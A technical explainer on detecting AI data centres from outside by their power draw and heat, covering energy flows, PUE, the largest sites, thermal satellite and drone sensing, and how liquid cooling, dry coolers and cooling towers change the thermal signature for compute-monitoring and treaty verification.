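# Detecting Industrial Compute Facilities from Outside by Their Heat and Power Draw, and How Liquid Cooling and Heat Reuse Change the Signal

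## What a computing facility takes in and gives off

A data centre is a building or group of buildings that houses computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Data centres for artificial intelligence hold chips specialised for training and running AI models, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), in tightly packed cabinets called racks. A rack of 72 recent Nvidia GPUs is a little over two metres tall and takes up about half a square metre of floor. Its processors use more than 100 kilowatts, compared with roughly 10 for a rack in an ordinary data centre, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer from the research organisation Epoch AI. A large site takes in as much electricity as a city and gives off nearly all of it as heat. Both flows cross the site's boundary, so each is a possible signature, a physical trace by which someone outside could notice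 or identify the facility.

Such traces could help governments and researchers find undeclared computing facilities, which are those that owners should have reported but did not. Several groups have proposed compute-monitoring regimes, in which states would account for large stocks of AI chips and confirm that the owners use them as agreed. Inspectors would visit the sites that owners declare. Unless someone can also find the undeclared ones, the regime "monitors only the compute that actors choose to show", as Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) write in *How to Catch a GPU*. They estimate from production and ownership figures that on the order of a million AI chips have no traceable owner, so a large hidden site is possible. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, add that a state may need to locate a rival's computing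 even without an agreement, because some deterrence schemes depend on it.

### From the grid connection to the outside air

Electricity reaches a large site on high-voltage lines and passes through a substation. In the example layout in *How AI Load Swings Reduce Datacenter Power Conversion Efficiency* (2026), a transformer then lowers the voltage from 35,000 volts to 415 or 480. The power next goes through an uninterruptible power supply, a battery-backed unit that keeps the servers running during an outage. At the rack, a power supply turns alternating current into direct current at about 50 volts, and regulators close to the chip lower that to about 1 volt.

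Each of these steps loses some energy as heat. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of the power problems of AI sites, puts the loss at 2–4% in the uninterruptible supply, 4–6% in the rack power supply and 8–12% in the regulators. At the middle of each range, of every 1,000 watt-hours that enter the uninterruptible supply, about 970 leave it, 920 leave the rack power supply and 830 reach the chips and memory. The other 170 warm the converters and the air or liquid around them.

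The 830 watt-hours that arrive also become heat. A transistor switches by charging and discharging a capacitance, and the resistance of the circuit turns that energy into heat. Computation leaves behind only a pattern of bits, whereas an aluminium smelter, for instance, stores some of its electricity in the metal as chemical energy. The light pulses that carry the results away through optical fibre hold a negligible amount of energy, and even the moving air and noise from the fans end up as slight warmth. Uptime Institute's *Heat reuse* (2023) describes virtually all the electricity that computing equipment consumes as turning into heat, and EUDCA, the European data-centre trade association, gives nearly 100% for servers, all year round. Scottish Enterprise's *Waste Heat from Data Centres* applies the same rule to whole sites and calls the heat low-grade, meaning only moderately warm. These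 figures follow from the conservation of energy.

In a modern AI site, liquid flows through metal plates on the chips, picks up their heat and passes it to a stream of water, which carries it to cooling equipment outdoors. If that equipment includes a chiller, which works like a refrigerator, the chiller moves the heat outside and adds heat from its own compressor, increasing the total. Cooling must remove heat as fast as the chips produce it, because a rack that draws 100 kilowatts can store very little heat before it fails. Batteries and tanks of cold water can make the heat leaving the site differ from the electricity entering it for minutes or hours, but the two are equal over a day. Measuring a site's heat therefore gives nearly the same quantity as reading its electricity meter.

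Even with better electrical design, each kilowatt-hour a facility takes in still comes out as a kilowatt-hour of heat. *From Grid to Chip* (2026), a survey of power systems for AI data centres, describes a move to 800-volt direct current and designs that place the last converters directly beneath the chip to cut losses. Smaller losses let an operator run more chips on the same supply.

Electricity generated on site is the main complication. OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, for example, was to start on its own gas-fired plant and connect to the grid later, according to Epoch AI. A simple gas turbine converts well under half of its fuel's energy into electricity and releases most of the rest as hot exhaust. A site powered this way gives off considerably more heat than its computers and cooling account for, while a utility's meter may register little or nothing.

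### Megawatts, overhead and chips

IT power is the electricity that servers (including storage) and network equipment use, in megawatts (MW), without cooling or other overhead. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, relates it to the whole site:

$$\text{PUE} = \frac{\text{total facility electricity}}{\text{electricity used by the IT equipment}}$$

A PUE of 1.0 would mean that cooling, lighting and the power equipment ahead of the racks used no energy. PUE is normally calculated from energy use over a period such as a year. Epoch AI's *Methodology* instead uses "peak PUE", the site's total power capacity divided by its IT capacity, which is slightly higher because cooling takes more power on hot days. Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for other operators unless it has better evidence. For Abilene in March 2026, it lists 206 MW of IT power and 288 MW in total, a ratio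 of 1.4.

PUE does not show how much electricity reaches the AI chips, because IT power also includes losses in the rack power supplies and regulators and the consumption of ordinary processors, memory and switches. For servers other than Nvidia's, Epoch AI multiplies the rated power of the AI chips by 1.74 to get IT power. At a PUE of 1.2, the chips would then take about 48% of the site's electricity, the rest of the IT equipment 35%, and cooling and other overhead 17%. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) likewise states that less than half of the power in an AI data centre goes to the chips. The split hardly affects how much heat the site produces, since all of the electricity ends up as heat.

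Because chips differ in speed, computing capacity can be measured in H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 GPU. Epoch AI calculates a site's capacity by adding up the peak speeds of all its AI chips, in 8-bit operations per second, and dividing by 1.979 × 10¹⁵, the peak speed of one H100. Capacity in this unit has no fixed relation to the site's energy use.

Computing capacity can still be roughly converted into power and heat. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10,000 H100-equivalents with about 10 MW of draw and the same amount of heat. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives the power draw of one H100 as 700 watts, so 10,000 would take 7 MW for the chips alone. Teague and colleagues put 100,000 actual H100s, with their servers and network, at up to about 150 MW, or 15 MW per 10,000. Newer chips do more arithmetic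 per watt, and the largest sites now running draw between 8 and 13 MW per 10,000 H100-equivalents, so 10 MW is a convenient round figure. It will probably fall as chips improve, and a given amount of computing will then give off less heat.

A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents has about 100 MW of IT power. At a PUE of 1.2, it draws 120 MW and gives off about 120 MW of heat, roughly 100 MW from the racks and 20 MW from pumps, fans, chillers and electrical gear. Over a day at full load, that comes to 2,880 megawatt-hours.

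Estimating IT power from heat is less certain. Epoch AI cites a 2025 average PUE of 1.09 across Google's data centres and an industry average of 1.44 for sites of 30 MW or more. An outside observer who measured exactly 120 MW of heat could therefore infer anything from 83 to 110 MW of IT power, depending on the PUE they assumed. The number of chips would be even less certain.

### How large the largest sites are

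At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI's database covered 99 AI data centres with a combined IT power capacity of 15.7 gigawatts (GW), or 20.4 GW including cooling and other overhead. New York City's peak demand is about 11 GW. These were the five largest by IT power, with the last column calculated by division.

| Site | Chip owner | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | MW per 10,000 H100-equivalents |
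|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 8.4 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 12.7 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 8.1 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 8.8 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 8.3 |

Colossus 2 would give off about 1,600 MW of heat at full load, assuming the database's average ratio of total to IT power, 1.3. Epoch AI counts buildings up to about 10 km apart as a single data centre, so the heat from one data centre in the table may come from several separate clusters of cooling equipment.

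These figures go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on 6 November, still ranked Colossus 2 second, at 946 MW, and projects 2,263 MW for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin by the second quarter of 2028. The record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

Sites outside the United States can be much smaller. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, which would put Horinger at about 100,000 H100-equivalents. There are also many data centres besides the AI sites. *Data center cooling choices shift water impacts across the grid* (2026) reports that US data centres of all kinds used an estimated 192 terawatt-hours in 2024, an average of about 22 GW.

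### Four tasks for an outside observer

"Detecting" a data centre can mean finding an unknown site, distinguishing a computing site from other industrial sites, telling whether a known site is running, or measuring how much it runs. Evidence that is sufficient for one of these tasks may be useless for another.

Finding an unknown site means searching a large territory without an address. Even Epoch AI, which works mostly in a country with public building permits and an active press, usually starts with a lead. It learned from the *New York Times* that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi, read that some were in Madison County, looked there for freshly cleared land, and matched the buildings to an Amazon site it already knew in Indiana. Epoch AI estimates that its database held 46% of the world's working AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Some of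 the rest may be missing only because Epoch AI gives priority to big sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. The estimate still gives a rough idea of how much capacity open sources can find when few owners are trying to hide it.

A searcher who finds a candidate site still has to determine whether it is a computing facility, because many other industrial sites are hot and draw power around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a steady 10 MW load blends in with smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospital campuses. Cryptocurrency mines are harder to rule out because they are computing sites too. US authorities have identified 137 of them, with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 MW. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates satellite images as unlikely to separate AI data centres from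 other data centres, and suggests that cooling equipment may be the best way to tell data centres from other industrial buildings.

Telling whether a known site is running is easier than finding an unknown one, because the observer can compare the site with itself on another date, or compare one building with an identical neighbour that has not yet opened. An ordinary photograph is weak evidence, since a finished building with its chillers in place can look much the same switched on or off, but the heat it gives off changes with use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes thermal imaging for this because a working data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range all day. Epoch AI already uses thermal imagery from drones to work out when some sites begin operating.

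Most public figures for computing sites describe capacity rather than how much the sites run. Epoch AI infers IT power largely from the size and number of cooling units, and says its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. An estimate of 100 MW therefore means the true value is probably between 71 and 140 MW. Epoch AI also says that average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. A thermal image that clearly shows a site is running may not reduce either uncertainty. But a rule that caps the total amount of computing requires a measure of how much a site runs, because a site at half load for two months can do about as much computing as one at full load for a single month.

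None of the four tasks reveals what the chips are computing. A facility that draws a hundred megawatts gives off the same heat whether it is training a new model, answering customers' questions or simulating the weather. One building can also serve several customers at once, and Epoch AI often cannot establish who uses a site even when it knows the location, owner and approximate power. The pattern of the draw over time may reveal more than the total, because chips working in step raise and lower their consumption together. But *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* notes that buffers in the racks, uninterruptible power supplies and on-site energy storage can smooth those swings before they reach the grid.

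## What a thermal sensor can and cannot measure

A thermal camera measures infrared radiation from the surfaces in view, but most of a data centre's heat leaves in moving air or water, so the camera cannot measure how many megawatts of heat leave the site. To estimate a facility's power from a thermal image, an analyst has to infer surface temperature from the radiation, and then heat from the temperature. The physics of the first step is fairly well understood, but the second depends on details of the site that an outsider may not know.

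### From a warm surface to a temperature reading

All objects emit infrared radiation, and warmer ones emit more. Over all wavelengths, a perfect emitter at absolute temperature $T$ gives off

$$M = \sigma T^4$$

watts per square metre, where $\sigma$ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. At 300 kelvin (27 °C) this comes to about 460 watts per square metre, strongest at a wavelength near 10 micrometres. Each further kelvin (K), which is the same step as a degree Celsius, adds about 6 watts.

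A real surface emits a fraction of the infrared that a perfect emitter would at the same temperature, and this fraction is its emissivity, $\varepsilon$. Water, soil, plants and most paints have emissivities above 0.9, but bare metal's can be 0.3 or lower. Bare metal reflects the infrared it does not absorb, so some of the infrared coming from a bare metal roof is reflected from the sky.

The radiation then has to cross the atmosphere. Water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb infrared at many wavelengths but let much of it through in two ranges, called atmospheric windows. The mid-wave window runs from about 3 to 5 micrometres and the long-wave window from about 8 to 14. A surface at 300 K emits roughly six times as much per micrometre of wavelength at 11 micrometres as at 4.5, so a long-wave sensor has more radiation to detect. But a mid-wave telescope can be smaller for the same sharpness,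 because the blur from diffraction grows with wavelength.

Landsat 9, an American government satellite, carries a long-wave sensor. Barsi, Montanaro and colleagues (2022), in *Early Radiometric Performance of Landsat-9 Thermal Infrared Sensor*, give an equation for the radiation that reaches it, which amounts to

$$L_{\text{sensor}} = \tau\,[\,\varepsilon L(T) + (1-\varepsilon)\,L_{\text{down}}\,] + L_{\text{up}}$$

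Here $L(T)$ is the radiation from a perfect emitter at the surface's temperature, and $\tau$ is the fraction of radiation that the air lets through. $L_{\text{down}}$ is radiation from the sky, some of which the surface reflects upwards, and $L_{\text{up}}$ is radiation that the air itself emits towards the sensor.

The simplest way to express the result is as a brightness temperature, the temperature at which a perfect emitter would give off the radiation that the sensor measured. This can be far from the surface's true temperature. For example, a painted roof with an emissivity of 0.95 and a bare metal roof with an emissivity of 0.3 might both be at 27 °C under a clear sky that radiates like a surface at −53 °C. At 10.9 micrometres, ignoring the air between the roofs and the sensor, their brightness temperatures would be about 24 °C and −20 °C respectively.

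This effect appeared when the British company SatVu's satellite builder tested a mid-wave camera at night from a light aircraft at 2,400 metres. eoPortal's *HotSat / SatVu* reproduces the images. Two buildings at the Stanlow oil refinery appear as black rectangles because they have low emissivity and lose little heat, and dark shapes around the docks at Birkenhead are probably metal roofs. An analyst who assumed that dark buildings were cold and therefore idle could misjudge any of these.

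To calculate the true temperature, an analyst needs values for everything else in the equation. For Landsat, the US Geological Survey (USGS) gets these from an emissivity database built with an older satellite instrument, a vegetation index and weather data on the air column (Haque, Hasan and colleagues, 2026, *ECCOE Landsat Quarterly Calibration and Validation Report*). If a building is newer than the database, the stored emissivity may describe whatever was there before, such as a field. An analyst who only wants to know whether a site has changed can often avoid this problem by comparing brightness temperatures of the same roof on different dates, because the roof's emissivity will be nearly the same each time.

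### Exhaust air, walls and cloud

The windows exist because air absorbs little infrared at those wavelengths, and a gas that absorbs little at some wavelength also emits little there. The exhaust from a dry cooler, an outdoor coil with fans that blow air across it, is just warmer air. A satellite measures the ground through many kilometres of air, so a few metres of air that are 10 or 20 K warmer make almost no difference. The air that carries away most of the heat is therefore nearly transparent to the sensor. The image mainly shows solid surfaces: exposed coils, fan decks, casings, pipes, roofs and transformers. Gas-turbine exhaust is a partial exception because it contains a lot of hot carbon dioxide and water vapour, and so is the visible plume of a cooling tower because it consists of droplets.

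The visible surfaces of cooling equipment radiate only a tiny part of the heat a site rejects. Suppose a site rejects 10 MW through coolers whose visible surface covers 500 square metres and is 15 K warmer than its surroundings. At about 6 watts per square metre per kelvin, that surface radiates about 45 kW more than it would at the temperature of its surroundings, which is less than 0.5% of the 10 MW. If the operator ran the fans faster, the coolers could reject the same 10 MW at a lower surface temperature. A thermal image therefore does not give the site's heat output in megawatts without a model of the cooling equipment and its airflow.

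Walls and roofs are opaque to infrared in both the mid-wave and long-wave bands, and ordinary window glass is opaque across the long-wave band. Indoor activity affects a thermal image only if it warms the outside of the building, and good roof insulation prevents most of that warming. Some press coverage overstates what thermal satellites can detect. For example, The National's *Heat-tracking satellite can see inside conflict zone buildings* (2026) describes cameras that can show human activity inside a structure.

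All but the thinnest cloud hides the ground from a thermal sensor, because water droplets absorb strongly in both infrared windows. The sensor records the temperature of the cloud instead. People also often claim that thermal imaging works through cloud, perhaps because it works in the dark or because they confuse it with radar, which passes through cloud but does not measure temperature. According to UP42's *SatVu*, a catalogue page from a company that resells satellite images, customers can limit cloud cover on a standard order but must accept any amount on a high-priority one. *ECOSTRESS Version 3 Level 2 Data Products Released* (2026) announces an improved method for screening out cloud in data from NASA's thermal instrument on the International Space Station.

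### Satellites and drones in service

The table compares the main sources of thermal images available to people without access to military satellites. The drone figures are typical for a camera flown 100 metres above the ground.

| Sensor | Pixel size | Stated sensitivity | Revisit | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat 8 and 9 | 100 m | under 0.05 K in the better band of Landsat 9 | 16 days each, 8 days together | Free |
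| ECOSTRESS | about 70 m | 0.1 K or better | within 4 days, at varying hours | Free |
| HotSat-2 | 3.5 m looking straight down | under 2 K | daily | Paid |
| Drone camera | about 0.1 m | about 0.05 K | on demand | Flight close to the site |

Sensitivity in this table means the smallest temperature difference that stands out from the sensor's own noise. It is separate from accuracy. Two teams checked Landsat 9 against instrumented buoys, and Barsi and colleagues found offsets of 0.16 K in one thermal band and 0.61 K in the other, several times the noise. A constant offset does little harm when an analyst compares neighbouring pixels, because it affects them all equally.

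Both Landsats were working at the end of 2025, though a fault in Landsat 9's solar-array drive stopped its imaging for six days that October, according to Haque and colleagues. Their thermal data come as 30-metre pixels, but Piksel's *Surface Temperature Satellite Data*, an Indonesian data guide, explains that the supplier resamples them from 100 metres, which adds no detail.

ECOSTRESS has been on the space station since 2018. AWS's data catalogue *NASA ECOSTRESS Project* notes that the station's orbit limits the instrument to places between 52 degrees north and 52 degrees south. This excludes all of Scandinavia and much of Russia and Canada. NASA JPL's *ECOSTRESS April/May Community Updates Digest* (2026) reports that the instrument averages more than 230 images a day and that in April 2026 its team presented a proposal to extend the mission. NASA was still issuing new versions of the data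 in August.

SatVu's HotSat satellites have much smaller pixels. HotSat-1 worked for only about six months before it failed in December 2023. HotSat-2 reached orbit on 30 March 2026, and *Satellite*, its entry in a World Meteorological Organization database, listed it as operational on 1 July. Commercial service had begun just before then (SatNews, *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite*, 2026). SatVu plans a constellation of eight and intended to launch another satellite in 2026, but HotSat-2 appears to be the only one working, so another failure would interrupt the service.

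Daily revisits also reduce detail. The European Space Agency's *About HotSat-1*, a page on HotSat-2's predecessor, lists a one-day revisit only if the satellite can look up to 45 degrees to the side, where the pixels grow to 6.8 metres. It also lists a capacity of 200 scenes a day, each covering about 16 square kilometres. At that rate, one satellite would need nearly six months of cloudless weather to photograph an area the size of France once. A single Landsat image covers about 31,000 square kilometres, as much as roughly 2,000 HotSat scenes. HotSat-2 is therefore suited to checking a known address, while the satellites that can search a whole country have pixels as large as a building.

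SatVu's own examples are of sites whose locations were already known. *First light, real insight* (2026) reports that HotSat-2 recorded activity at a refinery in Santiago de Cuba on 25 April, two days before the Cuban government announced its first refined products from domestic crude. It also reports that a gas-liquefaction plant in Australia, imaged at night, was running at 50% of capacity, but does not explain how SatVu arrived at the figure. The Cuban image is fair evidence that the satellite can show whether a refinery is running. However, refineries have furnaces and flares hundreds of degrees hotter than the air, while a data centre's cooling equipment may be only 10 or 20 K warmer.

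More thermal satellites are on the way. EarthDaily (2026), a Canadian company, reports that it has eight of ten satellites in orbit, which together cover all land every two days, though with thermal pixels of 120 metres. *Hydrosat Advances Sovereign Thermal Imaging Offering with Complementary Nyktòs and Osiris Programs* (Faleti, 2026) describes a Hydrosat programme to develop high-resolution thermal imaging for government intelligence customers. The National reports that the United States is thought to have powerful thermal satellites whose images it shares only with its closest intelligence allies. Published specifications may therefore understate what a few states can do.

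### How a warm surface fades in a large pixel

Each pixel records the average radiation from all the ground it covers. If a warm surface fills a fraction $f$ of the pixel and is hotter than the rest by $\Delta T$, the pixel's temperature rises by about

$$\Delta T_{\text{pixel}} \approx f\,\Delta T$$

In the earlier example, 500 square metres of cooling equipment is 15 K warmer than its surroundings. It fills 5% of a 100-metre pixel, which covers 10,000 square metres, and raises the pixel's measured temperature by about 0.75 K. In a 70-metre pixel the rise is about 1.5 K. A 3.5-metre pixel covers only 12 square metres, so about 40 fit within the equipment's area and show the full 15 K.

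This linear mixing is an approximation, because the sensor averages radiation, which rises faster than temperature. Averaging the radiation at 10.9 micrometres from surfaces at 300 K and 315 K gives 0.80 K instead of 0.75 K. The position of the equipment matters much more. If it sits where the corners of four Landsat pixels meet, each pixel receives a quarter of the extra radiation and warms by only about 0.2 K. The formula also assumes equal emissivities, so a bare metal casing could add much less than its temperature suggests. The sensor's optics also blur some of the signal into neighbouring pixels.

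A rise of 0.75 K is 15 times the noise of Landsat 9's better thermal band, so the instrument can detect it. Recognising it is harder, because neighbouring pixels of car park, grass and roof can easily differ by several kelvin for reasons unrelated to computing. A rise this small would not stand out in a search across a city, but it might show up in a long series of images of one site if the analyst could account for the weather.

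HotSat-2's sensitivity figure is about 40 times worse than Landsat's, but if equipment fills whole pixels and is 15 K warmer than its surroundings, the difference is still more than seven times that figure. A large roof only 1 K warmer than its neighbours would be hard to pick out in any single HotSat-2 pixel, although averaging many pixels would reduce random noise. Landsat could register such a roof if it covered a few hectares, because its noise is lower.

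### Waste heat compared with sunlight

A computing site and the sun both warm the ground, so it helps to put the two in the same units. If a site gives off 100 MW from a plot of 50 hectares (500,000 square metres), the average is

$$\frac{100{,}000{,}000\ \text{W}}{500{,}000\ \text{m}^2} = 200\ \text{W/m}^2$$

Clear midday sunshine delivers about 1,000 watts per square metre. Much of the United States receives an average of 150 to 250 over the whole year, nights included. The site therefore releases about as much heat as the sun supplies to its plot, although most of the site's heat goes into the air and very little into the ground.

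A facility's heat quickly becomes small relative to sunlight as it spreads outward. A circle of 10 km radius covers 314 million square metres, so 100 MW of heat spread over it adds about 0.3 watts per square metre, less than a five-hundredth of average sunlight across most of its range. Ground that lost heat only by radiation would warm by about 0.05 K, and real ground would warm less because it also loses heat to the air. Even the 1,600 MW of a site like Colossus 2 would add only about 5 watts per square metre over the same circle. These figures provide a check on studies that report measurable warming kilometres from a data centre.

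Sunlight also heats surfaces within the site unevenly. A dark roof in summer sun can become tens of kelvin hotter than the air while a white roof beside it stays close to air temperature, so a 15 K contrast from cooling equipment is easy to mistake for a difference in paint. Mid-wave sensors also pick up reflected sunlight. At 3.7 micrometres, a 300 K surface that reflects a tenth of strong sunlight reflects about as much radiation as it emits. At 4.9 micrometres, it reflects less than a tenth as much as it emits. HotSat-1 therefore used a filter by day that passed only 4.5 to 5 micrometres, and removed it at night to collect everything from 3.7.

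After sunset, the facility keeps giving off heat while the sun's heat slowly fades from its surroundings. SatNow's *SatVu Begins Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Imaging Satellite* describes a night image of Riyadh in which the roads still radiate the day's heat. In the aircraft trial, lakes stay bright at night because they cool more slowly than land. The last hours before dawn are therefore usually best. HotSat-2 misses them because it passes near noon and midnight, but ECOSTRESS passes at changing times that sometimes include them. Landsat usually collects its images in mid-morning. It takes some at night, but USGS makes its standard surface-temperature product only when the sun is well above the horizon, so anyone using night images has to make the corrections themselves.

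Weather still affects thermal readings at night. Suppose a transformer casing sheds 150 watts per square metre. If still air and radiation together remove 10 watts per square metre for each kelvin of temperature difference, the casing settles 15 K above its surroundings. If a breeze raises that rate to 25 watts, the casing settles only 6 K above its surroundings, with no change in electrical load. Rain cools surfaces further, and snow can cover a roof completely.

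The background around the site also changes with the season, because vegetation, soil moisture and the height of the sun vary. Humid summer air also lets less radiation through. If the transmitted fraction falls from 0.9 on a dry winter night to 0.6 on a humid summer one, a true contrast of 15 K measures about 13.5 K at the sensor in winter and about 9 K in summer. An analyst who didn't correct for the air could conclude that the site had cut its load by a third. Comparing the site with an identical unopened neighbour in the same image avoids this error, because both are subject to the same wind and humidity.

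## How liquid cooling changes the heat signature

A data centre that draws 100 MW still gives off 100 MW of heat when its chips are liquid-cooled. Liquid cooling can change which surfaces get warm, how warm they get and where on the site they are. These depend mostly on the outdoor cooling equipment, and liquid-cooled chips can work with almost any type.

### From the chip to the outdoor equipment

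In a conventional air-cooled data centre, fans inside the servers blow air over the chips and into the room. Indoor units pass the hot air over coils of cold water, and pumps send the warmed water towards equipment outside. *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues, 2025), an industry guide from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes this layout as common in data centres that rent out space. Many "air-cooled" sites therefore already send their heat out of the building in water. Liquid cooling uses liquid instead of air to carry heat from the chips to that water.

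Liquid cooling usually uses metal plates on the chips, called cold plates. The alternative is immersion, where whole servers sit in a tank of fluid that does not conduct electricity. In *Exploring Liquid Cooling for Next-Gen Business Applications*, an article from the data-centre company Equinix, Read and Schulz (2023) say that cold plates are the most widely adopted method, partly because they fit standard cabinets.

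The warmed coolant flows to a coolant distribution unit, which contains pumps, controls and a heat exchanger. There the coolant passes its heat to a separate loop of facility water and returns to the chips. One unit typically handles more than 1 MW and serves several racks. The facility water carries the heat to the heat-rejection equipment, where it leaves the site, usually into the air.

Some operators put liquid-cooled racks in older buildings that lack suitable pipes. Cold plates take the heat from the chips, but a radiator beside the racks releases it into the room. The building's existing system then removes it, so an outside observer would see the same coolers as before the conversion. In *Liquid Cooling to Scale in AI Data Centers* (2025), the Taiwanese market-research firm TrendForce expected this liquid-to-air method to be the mainstream choice in the short term, with liquid-to-liquid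 systems gaining quickly from 2027.

### Chillers, dry coolers and towers

Air-cooled chillers are the most common heat-rejection equipment. In Uptime Institute's *DLC adoption remains slow and steady* (2025), 35% of respondents named them as their data centre's main system. A chiller evaporates a refrigerant at low pressure, which draws heat from the facility water. A compressor then raises the refrigerant's pressure and temperature until it is hotter than the outdoor air, and fans cool the refrigerant by blowing air across a coil. The coil, the compressor casing and the metal around the fans all become warm. The chiller consumes no water, but it needs a lot of electricity in hot weather. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe a unit with 18 fans that removes 2 MW of heat and draws 500 kW of electricity when the outdoor air is at 35 °C. The unit therefore releases 2.5 MW of heat.

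Like an air-cooled chiller, a dry cooler has a coil and fans, but it has no compressor. The facility water flows directly through the coil, so the cooler works only while that water is hotter than the air. The largest units also remove about 2 MW, with more than 20 fans each. From above, a dry cooler and an air-cooled chiller can look nearly the same.

A cooling tower cools water by evaporating some of it. Warm water trickles over a honeycomb of sheets while a large fan draws air up through it, and the water that doesn't evaporate falls into a basin, cooler. A typical large tower unit, or cell, removes 7 or 8 MW, several times as much as a dry cooler. Towers often work with water-cooled chillers, though a Google campus in Belgium uses none. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that water-cooled chillers usually sit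 indoors, out of sight of satellites.

According to the same Federation study, cooling towers in photographs have a few large circular fan openings in a row or cluster, while air-cooled chillers are boxes with grids of small fans that are generally visible only when pixels are smaller than 30 cm. The first Colossus site in Memphis has both towers and chillers.

Hybrid units add wet pads to a dry cooler or an air-cooled chiller. Incoming air evaporates water from the pads and cools before it reaches the coil. The operator can turn the water off when the weather is cool, or too humid for the pads to help, so a unit may use water in summer but not in winter.

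Some large data centres draw in outside air through wall openings, pass it through the servers and blow it out through exhaust fans. They have no separate outdoor coolers. Microsoft and Meta have built many sites this way, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues believe Amazon does something similar. On hot days the operator evaporates water into the incoming air. Microsoft (2025) expects its planned buildings of this type in Georgia to use water for cooling less than 15% of the year, when the temperature passes 29.4 °C. This method can also cool AI chips. Epoch AI says a standard Amazon building with no obvious fans outside can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips, but expects the design to become less viable as racks get denser.

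### Moving 100 megawatts by air, water or evaporation

Heat that raises the temperature of air or water is called sensible heat. The flow needed to carry it follows from

$$Q = m\,c\,\Delta T$$

where $Q$ is the heat flow in watts, $m$ is the mass of air or water passing each second, $c$ is its specific heat (the energy that warms one kilogram by one kelvin) and $\Delta T$ is the temperature rise. Suppose a site has 100 MW to remove. Air has a specific heat of about 1,005 joules per kilogram per kelvin, so if the air warms by 15 K, the site needs

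$$m = \frac{100{,}000{,}000}{1{,}005 \times 15} \approx 6{,}600\ \text{kg/s}$$

That is about 5,500 cubic metres of air per second. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues' rule of thumb for air-cooled servers gives about 7,900 cubic metres per second for 100 MW. At that flow, the air warms by 10 or 11 K.

Water has a specific heat of about 4,186 in the same units and is far denser. If it warms by 10 K, the flow is

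$$m = \frac{100{,}000{,}000}{4{,}186 \times 10} \approx 2{,}400\ \text{kg/s}$$

or 2.4 cubic metres per second. The volume is less than a two-thousandth of the air's, which is why pipes can serve racks that no practical draught could cool. The site does not consume this water, because the same water goes round the loop.

Evaporation absorbs latent heat, which turns water into vapour without raising its temperature. At ordinary outdoor temperatures it takes about 2.43 million joules to evaporate a kilogram of water. If evaporation removed all of the heat, the site would lose

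$$m = \frac{100{,}000{,}000}{2{,}430{,}000} \approx 41\ \text{kg/s}$$

or about 3,500 cubic metres a day. Industry figures fall on both sides of this. NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*, a company article about its newest cooling design, gives 2.6 million gallons per megawatt per year for conventional towers, which comes to about 2,700 cubic metres a day for 100 MW. A US Department of Energy estimate that Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues cite, of more than 2 litres per kilowatt-hour, implies at least 4,800. A tower sheds some heat by simply warming the air, and few sites run at full load all year, so actual use can be lower than the calculation. It can be higher because chillers add heat of their own and operators flush out some water to stop minerals building up.

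A real site combines these methods. With cold plates and dry coolers, 2.4 cubic metres of water a second carry the heat out of the building, and 6,600 kilograms of air a second then carry it off the site. Liquid cooling therefore moves the large airflow from the server hall to the yard outside. Unless the operator sends the heat to a river or a heating network, it leaves in warmed air, water vapour or both.

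The equipment needed to reject 100 MW of heat looks quite different in each case. At the unit sizes above, a facility would need about 50 dry coolers with more than 1,000 fans in total. It would also need about 50 units if it used air-cooled chillers, but on a 35 °C afternoon they would draw 25 MW of electricity and release 125 MW of heat. Water-cooled chillers move roughly seven units of heat for each unit of electricity, so they would add about 14 MW, and around 15 tower cells could reject the total. Operators also install spare units, so actual counts are higher.

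### Why a working cooling tower can look cold

Evaporation can cool water below the temperature of the surrounding air. The limit is the wet-bulb temperature, the lowest that air can reach when water evaporates into it, which depends on humidity. On a 35 °C afternoon with 25% relative humidity, it is about 21 °C. A good cooling tower might then cool its water to about 25 °C, 10 °C below the air. In a thermal image, the wet parts of the tower could be the coolest objects on the site, even at full load. The effect is much smaller in a humid climate. At 32 °C and 75% relative humidity, the wet-bulb temperature is about 28 °C.

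In winter the contrast reverses, and the tower looks warm. The operator does not want the tower to freeze and does not need very cold water, so the water may be at 15 or 20 °C while the air is near zero. An analyst who expects a running site to look hot in every season would misread the summer image.

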